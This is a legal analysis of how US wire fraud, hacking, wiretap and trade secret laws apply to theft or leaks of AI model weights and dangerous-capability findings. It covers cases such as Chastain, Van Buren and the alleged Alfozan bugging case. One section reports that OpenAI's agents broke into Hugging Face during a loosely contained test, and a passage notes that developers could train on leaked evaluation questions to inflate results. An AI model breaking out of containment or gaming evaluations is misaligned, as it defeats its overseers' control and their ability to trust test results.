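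The main authority for treating confidential information as property is *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). R. Foster Winans wrote a *Wall Street Journal* column that could move share prices. He told brokers its contents before publication, and they traded on the information. The Supreme Court held that the unpublished columns were the newspaper's property because it had gathered the material at its own expense in order to sell it. The *Journal* had lost no money, but Winans had deprived it of the exclusive use of its information, which was enough for wire fraud.

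Model weights fit this reasoning well. The developer spends heavily to produce them, sells access to what they can do, and depends on others not having them. An unreleased model is also valuable to a developer that uses it for its own research, just as Goldman's trading system was valuable because only Goldman could use it.

The Supreme Court has since refused to treat every useful power or piece of information as property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the defendant lied to Louisiana to get licences for video poker machines. The Court held that an unissued licence was not property in the state's hands, because the state's interest lay in regulating gambling. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), New Jersey officials invented a traffic study to justify closing lanes to a bridge, which they did to punish a mayor who had not endorsed the governor. The Court overturned their convictions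 because they had set out to change a regulatory decision, not to take the lanes or the workers' time.

In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a private contractor had arranged for bidding rules to favour his company. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the public body awarding the work of information it needed to make economic decisions. The Supreme Court rejected this theory because the law has not traditionally treated a right to such information as property. Accepting the theory could have made almost any lie in business a federal crime.

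These decisions left it unclear whether a company's confidential information is property if it has no commercial value. The Second Circuit addressed that question in the case of Nathaniel Chastain, who worked for OpenSea, a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital items traded on a blockchain). Chastain chose which NFTs to feature on OpenSea's website. He bought about fifteen of them in advance, mostly through anonymous accounts, and sold them after the publicity raised their prices, making about $57,000. The trial judge told the jury that his choices could be OpenSea's property even if they had no economic value to the company.

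The majority in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Chastain* (2025) held that this instruction was wrong. OpenSea received the same 2.5 per cent fee whichever items it featured and did not trade them itself. The majority pointed out that *Carpenter* relied on older cases about commodity prices, pesticide data and news, all of which had commercial value to their owners. A company may also collect confidential information, such as the access codes to its building, for business reasons without having a traditional property right in it.

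Judge José Cabranes dissented, arguing that the majority had invented an extra requirement. Under *Carpenter*, it is "sufficient" for a company to lose the exclusive use of its information. He reasoned that commercial value is either unnecessary or inherent in confidential business information. His reading of the sentence in *Carpenter* is fair, but the majority's rule seems to fit better with *Ciminelli*, which limits the statute to interests that the law has long recognised as property.

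In January 2026 prosecutors decided not to retry Chastain. Roy (2026), in *US drops case against ex-OpenSea executive in NFT insider trading probe*, reports that they considered the time he had already spent in prison and the forfeiture of about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The Second Circuit has cited its *Chastain* decision in later cases such as *United States v. Fishbein*, on how to review challenges to jury instructions. The decision binds federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is free to adopt Cabranes's view instead.

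### Whether a broken promise is deception

Taking property is not wire fraud unless the taker deceives someone. Almost every insider with access to weights has signed a confidentiality agreement, but breaking that agreement is not by itself wire fraud. The majority in *Chastain* repeated the Supreme Court's statement that fraud requires more than breach of a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that an employee or agent owes. It also rejected an instruction that let the jury convict Chastain for departing from "fundamental honesty and fair play".

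A promise can be fraudulent if the person never meant to keep it. In *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2016), the Second Circuit held that deliberately breaking a contract is not fraud if the promise was honest when made. An engineer who signs an agreement in good faith and decides two years later to take the weights has not made a fraudulent promise. But if the developer asked for a renewal every year and the engineer signed one after planning the theft, that renewed promise would be fraudulent. Société Générale required its staff to renew such commitments periodically.

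Insiders can also deceive their employer by pretending to be loyal while they take its information. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court compared this to embezzlement. Winans kept working for the *Journal* and pretended to guard its secrets, even telling his editors about other people's leaks. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), an insider trading case, the Court explained that someone who tells the owner of information that they plan to trade on it does not deceive the owner, but few people who steal model weights will tell the developer their plans.

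The departing engineer is therefore likely to commit wire fraud if they conceal the copying, for example by telling a colleague that the transfer is a routine backup. The ideological leaker might too, and wanting to give the weights away would be no defence. The case is weaker if the leaker has routine access, tells no lies, and posts the weights openly within an hour of copying them. A prosecutor could still argue that the leaker silently betrayed the developer's trust. *Carpenter* gives that argument some support, but Winans did considerably more to deceive his employer.

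People who share the weights after a leak are harder to convict. In 1994 prosecutors charged David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with conspiring to commit wire fraud by running an online bulletin board where people could copy commercial software for free. LaMacchia made no money from it. The judge relied on *Dowling* to dismiss the case and distinguished *Carpenter* because LaMacchia had no relationship of trust with the software companies. A stranger who reposts leaked weights has no such relationship with the developer either.

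Outsiders can commit wire fraud by lying to get access. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor had won work on transport projects in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The contractor argued that the state had received the painting it paid for. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because a person who uses a material lie to obtain someone's money or property can be guilty even without meaning to cause a financial loss. A bogus testing company that lied about its owners to obtain a copy of the weights therefore could not defend itself by showing that it had paid the full price.

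A company that opens false accounts to distil a model could face the same argument. The prosecutor would have to show that the model's answers are property and that the company did more than get around the developer's choice of customers. If the developer lost only control over whom it deals with, the case begins to look like *Ciminelli*.

The foreign intruder's liability for wire fraud may depend on whether they deceived anyone. *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009) was a civil case about a hacker who traded on an unpublished earnings report. The Second Circuit said that misrepresenting one's identity to get into a computer is deceptive, but that exploiting a weakness in its code may be mere theft. By that reasoning, an intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password has a weaker defence to wire fraud than one who exploits a software flaw.

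### Findings held by companies, evaluators and government agencies

Capability findings are a much weaker basis for wire fraud than weights because, under *Chastain*, the information must have commercial value to its holder. The trade secret definition is slightly different and requires that the information have value because other people don't know it.

A developer's findings about cyberattacks may meet the *Chastain* test. A company that sells security services can use a newly discovered flaw to protect its customers, and has spent money finding it. A procedure for making a pathogen is more like the code to a building's door. The company has good reason to keep it secret, and a criminal might pay for it, but it earns the company no money.

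Prosecutors could argue instead that a leak would make the developer lose customers. They succeeded with a similar argument in *United States v. Grossman* (1988), where a lawyer had misused a client's confidential information. His firm couldn't trade on the information, but partners testified that keeping it confidential protected the firm's reputation and helped it keep clients. However, a law firm sells confidentiality as part of its service, whereas a developer may lose business because the findings reveal that its model gives users dangerous help. In *Chastain*, the court held that reputational harm was too abstract if it did not affect the company's economic interests.

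Worried employees have the most at stake in this dispute, because if every finding that a company keeps to itself is property, secretly copying evidence of danger for a journalist could be a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The majority in *Chastain* quoted *Pearson v. Dodd* (1969), in which a senator's staff had secretly copied his files and given them to newspaper columnists. The appeals court in Washington held that the columnists were not liable for conversion, the civil equivalent of theft, partly because the information in the files was not the sort the law protects as property. It distinguished the files from literary works, scientific research and information gathered to be sold. A developer could call its evaluations scientific research, but a memo about whether to disclose the results would be closer to the senator's files.

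An outside evaluator may have a weaker property claim than the developer. If it charges developers for confidential testing, it can argue, like the law firm in *Grossman*, that a leak would drive clients away. An evaluator that tests models for free and relies on donations would have to persuade a court that losing donors or access to models is a commercial harm. If the contract gives the developer ownership of the findings, prosecutors might do better to name the developer as the victim. But the leaker deceived the evaluator, and courts disagree about whether the person deceived must also be the one who loses the property.

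The closest precedent for an evaluator's leak involves the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress set up to inspect auditors of public companies. People at the board told the accounting firm KPMG which of its audits the board planned to inspect, so that the firm could improve them first. The Justice Department quoted a message in which one of these people, Jeffrey Wada, offered a former colleague at KPMG the "grocery list" for the year. An employee of an AI evaluator could similarly help a developer by revealing which tests its next model will face.

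A jury convicted Wada and a KPMG partner, David Middendorf, of wire fraud in 2019. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports that the appeals court sent the cases back in December 2023 so that the government could dismiss them. The next month, a judge vacated the conviction of another former KPMG partner, David Britt, because prosecutors had no proof of one element of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets Wire Fraud Conspiracy Conviction Expunged* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that Holder, the former colleague and onetime board inspections leader who received Wada's message, also had her convictions thrown out, as did two more people who had pleaded guilty. The board is formally a private body, but its plans concerned regulation. A private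 evaluator with paying clients and no power over developers could therefore still argue that its findings are property.

The Second Circuit's *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022), a case about leaks from the federal agency that runs Medicare, undid the PCAOB convictions. An agency employee had revealed planned changes to the agency's payment rates for medical care, and a hedge fund used the information to bet against companies that the changes would hurt. In 2019 the court upheld the convictions for wire fraud and for converting government property under section 641 of the criminal code. After *Kelly*, the Supreme Court told the Second Circuit to reconsider, and the Justice Department changed sides, arguing that confidential government information must typically have economic value in the agency's hands to count as property under the fraud statutes.

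In its second decision, the Second Circuit agreed that the planned rates were not the agency's property. The agency does not sell anything, and an early leak leaves it in exclusive control of its regulations and has no direct effect on public funds. The judges allowed the government to drop the fraud and conversion charges. They also described an earlier case against a woman named Aytes, who had taken paper and electronic documents from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that contained plans for winding up four banks in a severe financial crisis. A jury found her guilty of stealing government property, but the trial judge acquitted her, and the government abandoned its appeal after deciding that the case was not meaningfully different from *Blaszczak*.

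Courts would probably treat a government agency's findings about a dangerous model like the plans for the banks. The agency spends public money to produce the findings, and their release could do great harm, but it has no plans to sell them. Prosecutors would therefore have to use laws that protect secrets for reasons other than their value as property, such as the Espionage Act. Weights that a developer has lent to the agency for testing are different because they remain the developer's property and keep their commercial value.

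## Hacking and eavesdropping laws that do not ask what the information is worth

Trade secret and wire fraud charges depend partly on what information is worth to its holder, so they are hard to apply to many capability findings. Hacking and eavesdropping laws depend on how someone gets the information. A prosecutor who can prove a break-in or a hidden microphone does not have to show that the information was a trade secret or that anyone would pay for it. But someone who takes frontier weights without breaking in may commit no offence under these laws, however much harm follows.

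### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the criminal code. Its broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost every machine connected to the internet. When Congress widened the offence in 1996, a Senate committee said its "crux" was the abuse of a computer to obtain information. The committee added that reading information counts as obtaining it, even if the intruder copies nothing.

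The value of the information affects only the penalty. The basic offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

Weights are worth more than $5,000. Capability findings may be too, even if nobody would buy them. In *United States v. Batti* (2011), an employee in an advertising agency's computer department had copied confidential files, including video footage. The Sixth Circuit held that when information has no readily ascertainable market price, a court may value it at what it cost to produce. A thorough evaluation of a frontier model costs far more than $5,000 in computing and staff time. On that reasoning, hacking into an evaluator's server to read a pathogen transcript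 would be a felony, even if the transcript did not qualify as a trade secret or property.

The foreign intruder in the test cases plainly violates section 1030(a)(2), whether the intruder used a stolen password or a software flaw. The Act also covers computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. It could therefore apply to an attack on weights that an American developer keeps in the Gulf, even if a charge under section 1831 failed. But the maximum sentence is much lower than for economic espionage, and the intruder would be just as hard to arrest.

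A developer can also sue under the Act, but usually only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The loss has to be something like the cost of investigating the intrusion or restoring the system. The commercial value of the stolen weights would probably not count, so a trade secret claim would normally bring in far more money.

A separate offence, section 1030(a)(1), protects restricted government information and carries up to ten years in prison. It covers only "restricted data" about nuclear weapons and materials, and information that the US government has determined, under an executive order or a statute, needs protection for reasons of national defence or foreign relations. The defendant must have reason to believe that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and must wilfully keep it or pass it to someone not entitled to receive it. A developer's own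 findings don't qualify merely because they are dangerous.

### Van Buren and the open gate

Most of the argument over the Act has concerned insiders. Under the Act, people exceed authorized access if they use permitted access to a computer to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". Appeals courts disagreed for years about whether this covered employees who were allowed to open a file but did so for a forbidden purpose.

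The Supreme Court settled this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database for about $5,000. The man who offered the money was cooperating with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The test is whether a user can enter a computer system and the particular area of it, such as a file, folder or database. Van Buren had access to the database, so his reason for searching it was irrelevant.

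Barrett relied heavily on the word "so" in the definition, which she read as "by using the computer access one has". The government wanted it to cover all the circumstances in which a person obtained the information, including the purpose. Barrett objected that this reading would criminalize anyone who broke an employer's rules by sending a personal email from a work computer. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that permission to use something for one purpose does not extend to every purpose, just as a valet may take a car to park it but not for a joyride.

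The majority left open whether a gate must be technical or can consist of a rule in a contract or workplace policy. The question matters to a developer whose rules bar most engineers from the weights directory but whose systems let all of them open it. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy takes the narrower view that prosecutors should bring a case of exceeding authorized access only if computer code or configuration, and not merely a policy, closes off the area. The charging policy does not bind judges or companies that sue.

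### Engineers with access and engineers with a borrowed password

The Act probably does not cover the departing engineer or the ideological leaker if their jobs gave them access to the weights. The engineer's plan to help a competitor and the leaker's plan to post the file make no difference. The same applies to an evaluator's employee who passes on transcripts from a project they worked on.

The position changes if the developer lets engineers run a model but uses technical controls to stop them downloading its weights. An engineer who gets around those controls has arguably entered an area that was closed. The same could be true of someone who defeats a system that requires a second person to approve any copying. Such controls therefore make theft harder and also more likely to break the hacking law.

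An engineer who logs in as a colleague to reach weights their own account can't open very likely violates the Act. The closest authority in California is the Ninth Circuit's second decision in *United States v. Nosal* (2016). David Nosal had left an executive search firm to start a competitor. Former colleagues who had also left took information from the firm's database by using the login of his old assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to it. The court held that they had no authorization, because the firm had revoked their access and the assistant had no power to restore it. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, worried that the ruling could make ordinary password sharing a crime.

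The Third Circuit has since rejected a claim over a shared password. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), an employee who was home sick had a colleague log in with her password and send her a spreadsheet. The court held that current employees who break workplace computer rules do not violate the Act without some form of code-based hacking. The two decisions are probably compatible. The employees in *Durenleau* were fetching a file that one of them was allowed to have, while an engineer who borrows a login to reach closed weights is bypassing the control meant to keep that engineer out. A defence lawyer would still cite *Durenleau*, particularly if the colleague had agreed to share the password.

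The worried employee probably would not break the Act by copying findings from their own project, but could break it by opening even one folder they are not authorized to access. If they use a manager's login to find out whether the company hid a bad result, they have obtained information without authorization, and section 1030(a)(2) has no exception for a good motive.

Companies that distil a competitor's model may also be liable under the Act. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act, but that a company does violate it by continuing to use the site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission. A firm that returns under false names after a developer has banned it therefore runs a real risk of liability. The developer would not have to prove that the model's answers were secret, which is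 the weakest part of its trade secret case.

### California's broader computer crime law

California Penal Code section 502 covers much of the conduct that *Van Buren* excluded from the federal Act. It punishes a person who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data". The words "without permission" apply to the taking, copying or use, so a person who is allowed to open a file can still break the law by copying it without permission.

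The Ninth Circuit adopted this reading in *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a case about Anthony Pellicano, a Hollywood private investigator who paid a police officer to search confidential databases. The court threw out the convictions under the federal Act because the officer had been allowed to use the databases. It upheld convictions for identity theft that depended on section 502, because the state law does not require unauthorized access.

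On that interpretation, the departing engineer and the ideological leaker violate section 502 if they copy weights in California. So does an evaluator's employee who copies transcripts without permission to leak them. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone would benefit or that the data had a price. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and the owner can also sue for damages and an injunction.

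Section 502 exempts acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment, meaning acts reasonably necessary to their work. An engineer who took weights to a competitor could hardly claim this exemption, but an evaluator who copied transcripts to a personal laptop to finish a report might. State courts have disagreed about how the section applies to insiders. In *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), an appeals court held that a police officer had not broken the law by looking up celebrities on a department computer. In *People v. Childs* (2013), another appeals court upheld the conviction of a San Francisco network engineer who had locked the city out of its network, and refused to limit the law to outside hackers. *Childs* concerned a different part of section 502, and no decision from California's highest court settles whether the law covers insiders who copy files.

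### Recording a conversation

Some of an AI company's most sensitive information is shared only in conversation, such as an evaluation result that staff discuss before anyone has written it down. The federal Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. § 2511) makes it a crime to intentionally use a device to intercept an oral communication, meaning spoken words whose speaker reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

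A meeting about how well a model can plan a biological attack has the same protection as a meeting about next year's prices or a trivial conversation. The offence also covers trying to use a device, so a person can be convicted even if the recorder captured nothing useful.

Federal law allows a person to record a conversation they take part in, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The worried employee could therefore record a meeting they attended, in order to show a regulator what a manager had said. California, however, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. Knowingly passing on the contents of an illegal recording can be a separate federal offence, although the Constitution protects some journalists who receive such a recording.

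The Wiretap Act is of little use against someone who copies stored weights. The Ninth Circuit held in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) that intercepting an electronic communication means acquiring it during transmission, which excludes copying it from a server afterwards. The Act could apply to an intruder who captured the weights while the developer was moving them between data centres.

### The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan

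In October 2026, prosecutors used section 2511 against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Everything that follows about his conduct is an allegation, and no court has tried the case.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in that room, where executives often discussed unpublished research, the company's technical progress and its dealings with governments. ABC News reports that OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that he allegedly used his wife's chatbot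 account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt its contents.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said at the time that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint did not explain what he meant to do with the recordings.

The interception charge suited an early arrest, because the recorder's contents were encrypted and investigators may not have known what was on it. Prosecutors later reported finding hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that these included dozens of recordings from OpenAI in September, many covering what "may be trade secrets". Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that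 at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and that Alfozan allegedly had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. In the same filing, prosecutors stressed that he did not attend many of the meetings he recorded, which would defeat a defence that he was a party to those conversations.

The alleged links to Saudi Arabia have come up mainly in the dispute over bail. Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family about AI projects in the kingdom and was in contact with the communications ministry. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and infant son left without him, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bond, an offer that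 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared to a blank cheque. Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports.

The defence asked again in November, in a motion that said prosecutors had admitted they had found no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The prosecutors answered that their investigation was incomplete. Moon reported on 24 November that they were alleging an affiliation with the Saudi government. The alleged Dropbox uploads and photographs of confidential files would not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if his own account gave him access to the files.

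Tse agreed the same day to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he told the court. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to pay half and that three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The judge was deciding whether Alfozan would return for trial, not whether he was guilty. Unlike a charge under section 1831, the interception charge doesn't require proof of spying.

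Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke the defendant's release, with a hearing on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. No ruling appears to have become public by 5 December. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027.

### When an AI system breaks in by itself

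If a person had broken into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, prosecutors would have an easy case under section 1030(a)(2). But they can't charge an AI agent, and the section applies only to someone who accesses a computer "intentionally".

A company can commit a crime through its employees, but normally only if an employee acting on its behalf had the necessary state of mind. OpenAI's staff set up a test, and nothing suggests that any of them meant the agents to attack another company. Carelessness is not enough, because even the parts of the Act that punish reckless damage apply only if the access was intentional.

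Someone who orders an agent to break into a server is as guilty as someone who uses any other hacking tool. The outcome is less clear for an employee who notices an attack under way and lets it continue to see what the agents will do. A prosecutor could argue that the employee intended the access from then on. A developer that repeated the July test with the same weak containment would know much more about the risk than OpenAI did the first time, but knowing that a break-in might happen is not the same as intending it, unless the developer was practically certain that it would.

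State officials have turned to laws other than hacking statutes. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law, which protects consumers, over what his office called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In Congress, a House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, 2026). Officials could presumably use that power without first proving that anyone intended a break-in.

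## Whether unpublished dangerous-capability findings are trade secrets

Hacking law protects capability findings only from people who had no right to open them. An evaluator's employee who leaks transcripts from their own project has probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a federal prosecutor would have to consider another charge, such as trade secret theft. No American court appears to have decided whether capability findings are trade secrets, and little legal writing addresses the question directly. A 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists as an open question which legal barriers prevent corporate espionage of AI secrets and how strong they are.

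The argument that unpublished dangerous-capability findings are trade secrets has three premises: the findings are technical information, their holder takes reasonable measures to keep them secret, and they have economic value because people who could profit from them don't know them. Most findings are plainly technical, and developers guard many of them closely. Economic value is much harder to show, especially for a finding that matters only because it is dangerous.

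### Technical information that its holder keeps secret

A score, a transcript or a method of testing a model is technical information in the ordinary sense. Villasenor told Congress that trade secret law can protect knowledge, gained through testing, of how to improve an AI system's performance. Similar tests produce knowledge of how much harm the system could do.

A defence lawyer could object that a trade secret must be something a company uses to make its product, not a report on the product's dangers. The best support is the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983). A consumer group had asked the agency for manufacturers' reports of complications with lenses implanted after cataract surgery. The court defined a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make goods and that results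 from innovation or substantial effort. It called the connection between the safety reports and production "tangential at best".

The objection should fail under section 1839(3), which covers "all forms and types" of technical information. The D.C. Circuit adopted its narrow definition only for the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts both trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release. A broad definition of trade secrets would have left almost nothing in the second category. At the time, the Department of Justice called the ruling a "sharp departure" from what courts had accepted. Most of the lens reports still stayed secret, because the court agreed that they were confidential commercial information.

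Developers can usually show that they take reasonable measures to keep their findings secret. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), giving outside evaluators a company's internal results helps them check its safety claims but increases the risk of a leak, so a cautious company may provide only a high-level account. A court would probably count that caution in the company's favour.

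Many developers also publish summaries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Publishing a summary ends the secrecy of its contents, but not of the underlying transcripts. The developer would still have to specify what it had withheld, so that a court could tell whether the summary had already disclosed it.

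Findings about a model that is on sale are harder to claim as secret, because anyone can buy access and test it. For *IBIB* (2026), staff at Iterate.ai, which sells business AI systems, spent $245.99 running eleven other systems to compare them. Serious tests of biological or cyber capability cost far more and need experts, but rival developers have the money and the experts. A finding is therefore more likely to qualify as a trade secret if outsiders can't repeat the test, either because the model is unreleased or because the evaluators removed its safeguards. *IBIB* notes that several providers' agreements restrict benchmarking. Whether breaking such a term makes the testing improper is as uncertain as it is for distillation.

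A company's claim that its findings are trade secrets is weak evidence that they are. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether source code qualifies without examining it, and that most companies assert secrecy whether or not the information qualifies. Capability findings have the same problem. Villasenor, who generally favours strong protection, warns against using AI trade secrets to avoid liability, and notes that a court can have experts examine the secrets under a protective order.

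### Why danger and embarrassment are not economic value

A developer may have good reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to competition. Publishing a procedure for growing a pathogen could kill people, and publishing a bad test result could drive customers away. But neither harm means that someone else could profit from knowing the information.

The main authority on safety data is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). To register a pesticide, a company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on the pesticide's effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, and objected that the EPA could use them to assess competitors' applications and could disclose much of them to the public. The Court held that the Constitution protects such data as property to the extent that state law makes them trade secrets. It did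 not have to decide whether safety data are trade secrets, because the two sides had agreed that much of Monsanto's material contained or related to trade secrets.

The Court explained in a footnote that the value of a trade secret lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. A competitor might use Monsanto's data to register its own product more easily or to improve its technology. But if disclosure revealed harmful side effects and sales fell, the loss would come from "a decrease in the value of the pesticide to consumers", not from a lost competitive advantage. The D.C. Circuit likewise excluded the effects of embarrassing publicity from competitive harm in *Public Citizen*. A developer would suffer the same kind of loss if customers left because they learned that its model helps people make weapons.

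*Monsanto* is less useful to AI developers than to pesticide makers in one respect. A rival that sells the same chemical can rely on the original company's tests to register its product. AI developers do not need a federal registration to release a model, and tests of one model are poor evidence about another with different weights.

AI developers are better off than pesticide makers in another respect. The Northern District of California's *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle* (1978) distinguished tests of how well a pesticide worked from tests of its hazards. Evaluations of AI models often measure both. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software measures a danger, but it also measures an ability that security companies pay for. A competitor may therefore have an interest in the result that it would not have in a pesticide's effect on fish.

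*Monsanto* also limits the protection a developer can expect for findings it gives to the government. The company had no claim over data it submitted after Congress provided for their disclosure, because it knew the conditions and wanted the registration. Congress could probably attach similar conditions to a licence for AI models.

The closest precedent for keeping information secret to protect other people is the Ninth Circuit's *Religious Technology Center v. Wollersheim* (1986). The Church of Scientology guarded its higher-level scriptures because it believed that members who read them too early, without supervision, would suffer spiritual harm. Thieves took some of the texts from its Copenhagen offices, and a breakaway church later offered its members essentially identical material. The trial judge treated the scriptures as trade secrets, relying heavily on the Church's elaborate security.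 The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a trade secret must give a commercial advantage, "presumably measurable in dollar terms", and the Church had told the trial court that it did not guard the texts for commercial reasons.

A developer that keeps a pathogen transcript secret is in much the same position, because the physical harm it fears, like spiritual harm, is not commercial.

A claim over texts from the same body of scripture was more successful in the Northern District of California's *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, had posted some of the texts on the internet. This time the organisation that controlled them showed that they earned money. Local churches paid it a share of the donations they received for services based on the texts, and this income met most of the various churches' running costs. The judge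 accepted that a non-profit can own a trade secret and that no type of information is excluded by its nature. The owner needed only potential competitors, and the texts did not have to be valuable to Erlich. An owner could support its case with evidence of what the information had cost to produce, how carefully it had been guarded and whether others would pay for it.

The Church still did not get an injunction on its trade secret claim. It had not defined its secrets clearly, and other people had already put some of the texts online. The judge was also "not entirely persuaded" that the texts had competitive value to future breakaway groups. *Netcom* helps an evaluator that earns fees from its tests, but it does not make every expensive, well-guarded document a trade secret.

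Both Scientology cases applied California's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, but they are relevant to federal law too. When the federal definition of a trade secret changed in 2016, the House committee explained that it did not intend the definition to differ meaningfully from the way courts understood it in states with the uniform law, according to a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

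A prosecutor could try a more literal reading, because section 1839(3) requires only that someone else could profit from disclosing or using the information, and does not mention competition. Someone who sold a pathogen procedure to terrorists would profit from disclosing it, as would a trader who bet against a developer's shares and then published a damning test result. But on this reading almost any technical secret that could embarrass a company would be a trade secret, and the requirement of independent economic value would exclude very little. *Wollersheim* and the committee's statement also count against it, and the rule of lenity would favour the defendant if a court were still in doubt.

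The broader trend is more favourable to developers. Varadarajan (2021) shows that courts have replaced strict limits on what counts as a business secret with a looser test based on how a company treats the information. For example, the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on the Freedom of Information Act removed the need to prove competitive harm, which the lens makers had to show. A judge who followed this trend might infer that findings have economic value because the developer guards them closely. That would be a mistake, because section 1839(3) requires both economic value and reasonable secrecy, each as a separate element.

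### Which findings have buyers or competitors

A bare score, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed, is worth most before the model is released, because rivals can measure much the same thing themselves once it is on sale. A rival that learned the score early could use it to decide when to release its own model and how much to charge. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a study of the government institutes that test AI models, adds that leaked results could guide competitors towards research they had not thought promising. A score for help with biological weapons would interest competitors less, unless it also showed an ability that drug companies would pay for.

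A private test set is probably the strongest candidate for protection. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains that evaluators hide their prompts from developers so that a benchmark stays useful for longer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators may also need to hide their scoring method, because developers could otherwise build a model to suit it. A developer that obtained the test could train its model on the questions and advertise a better result, so keeping them secret has clear economic value. Even a test set drawn entirely from published papers could qualify, because under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions a novel compilation can be a trade secret even if each part of it is generally known.

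An evaluator can easily lose trade secret protection for its test questions. To test a closed model, it normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer has more to gain from seeing them than almost anyone else. If the developer has no duty to keep them confidential, they are no longer a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose a system that cryptographically guarantees that the developer does not receive the questions, while also keeping the weights confidential. Using this system would be good evidence that the evaluator took reasonable measures to protect its questions, but a written promise from the developer not to keep them or train on them would probably be enough.

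A method of drawing out a capability might be a set of instructions, a combination of tools or some extra training. If the method works on many models, a rival could use it to improve its own products, which makes it hard to distinguish from other techniques that AI companies guard. The study of government institutes warns that evaluators' methods can help people misuse models, and that safety research is difficult to separate from research that makes models more capable. This overlap makes the methods riskier to share, but it also strengthens the claim that they are trade secrets.

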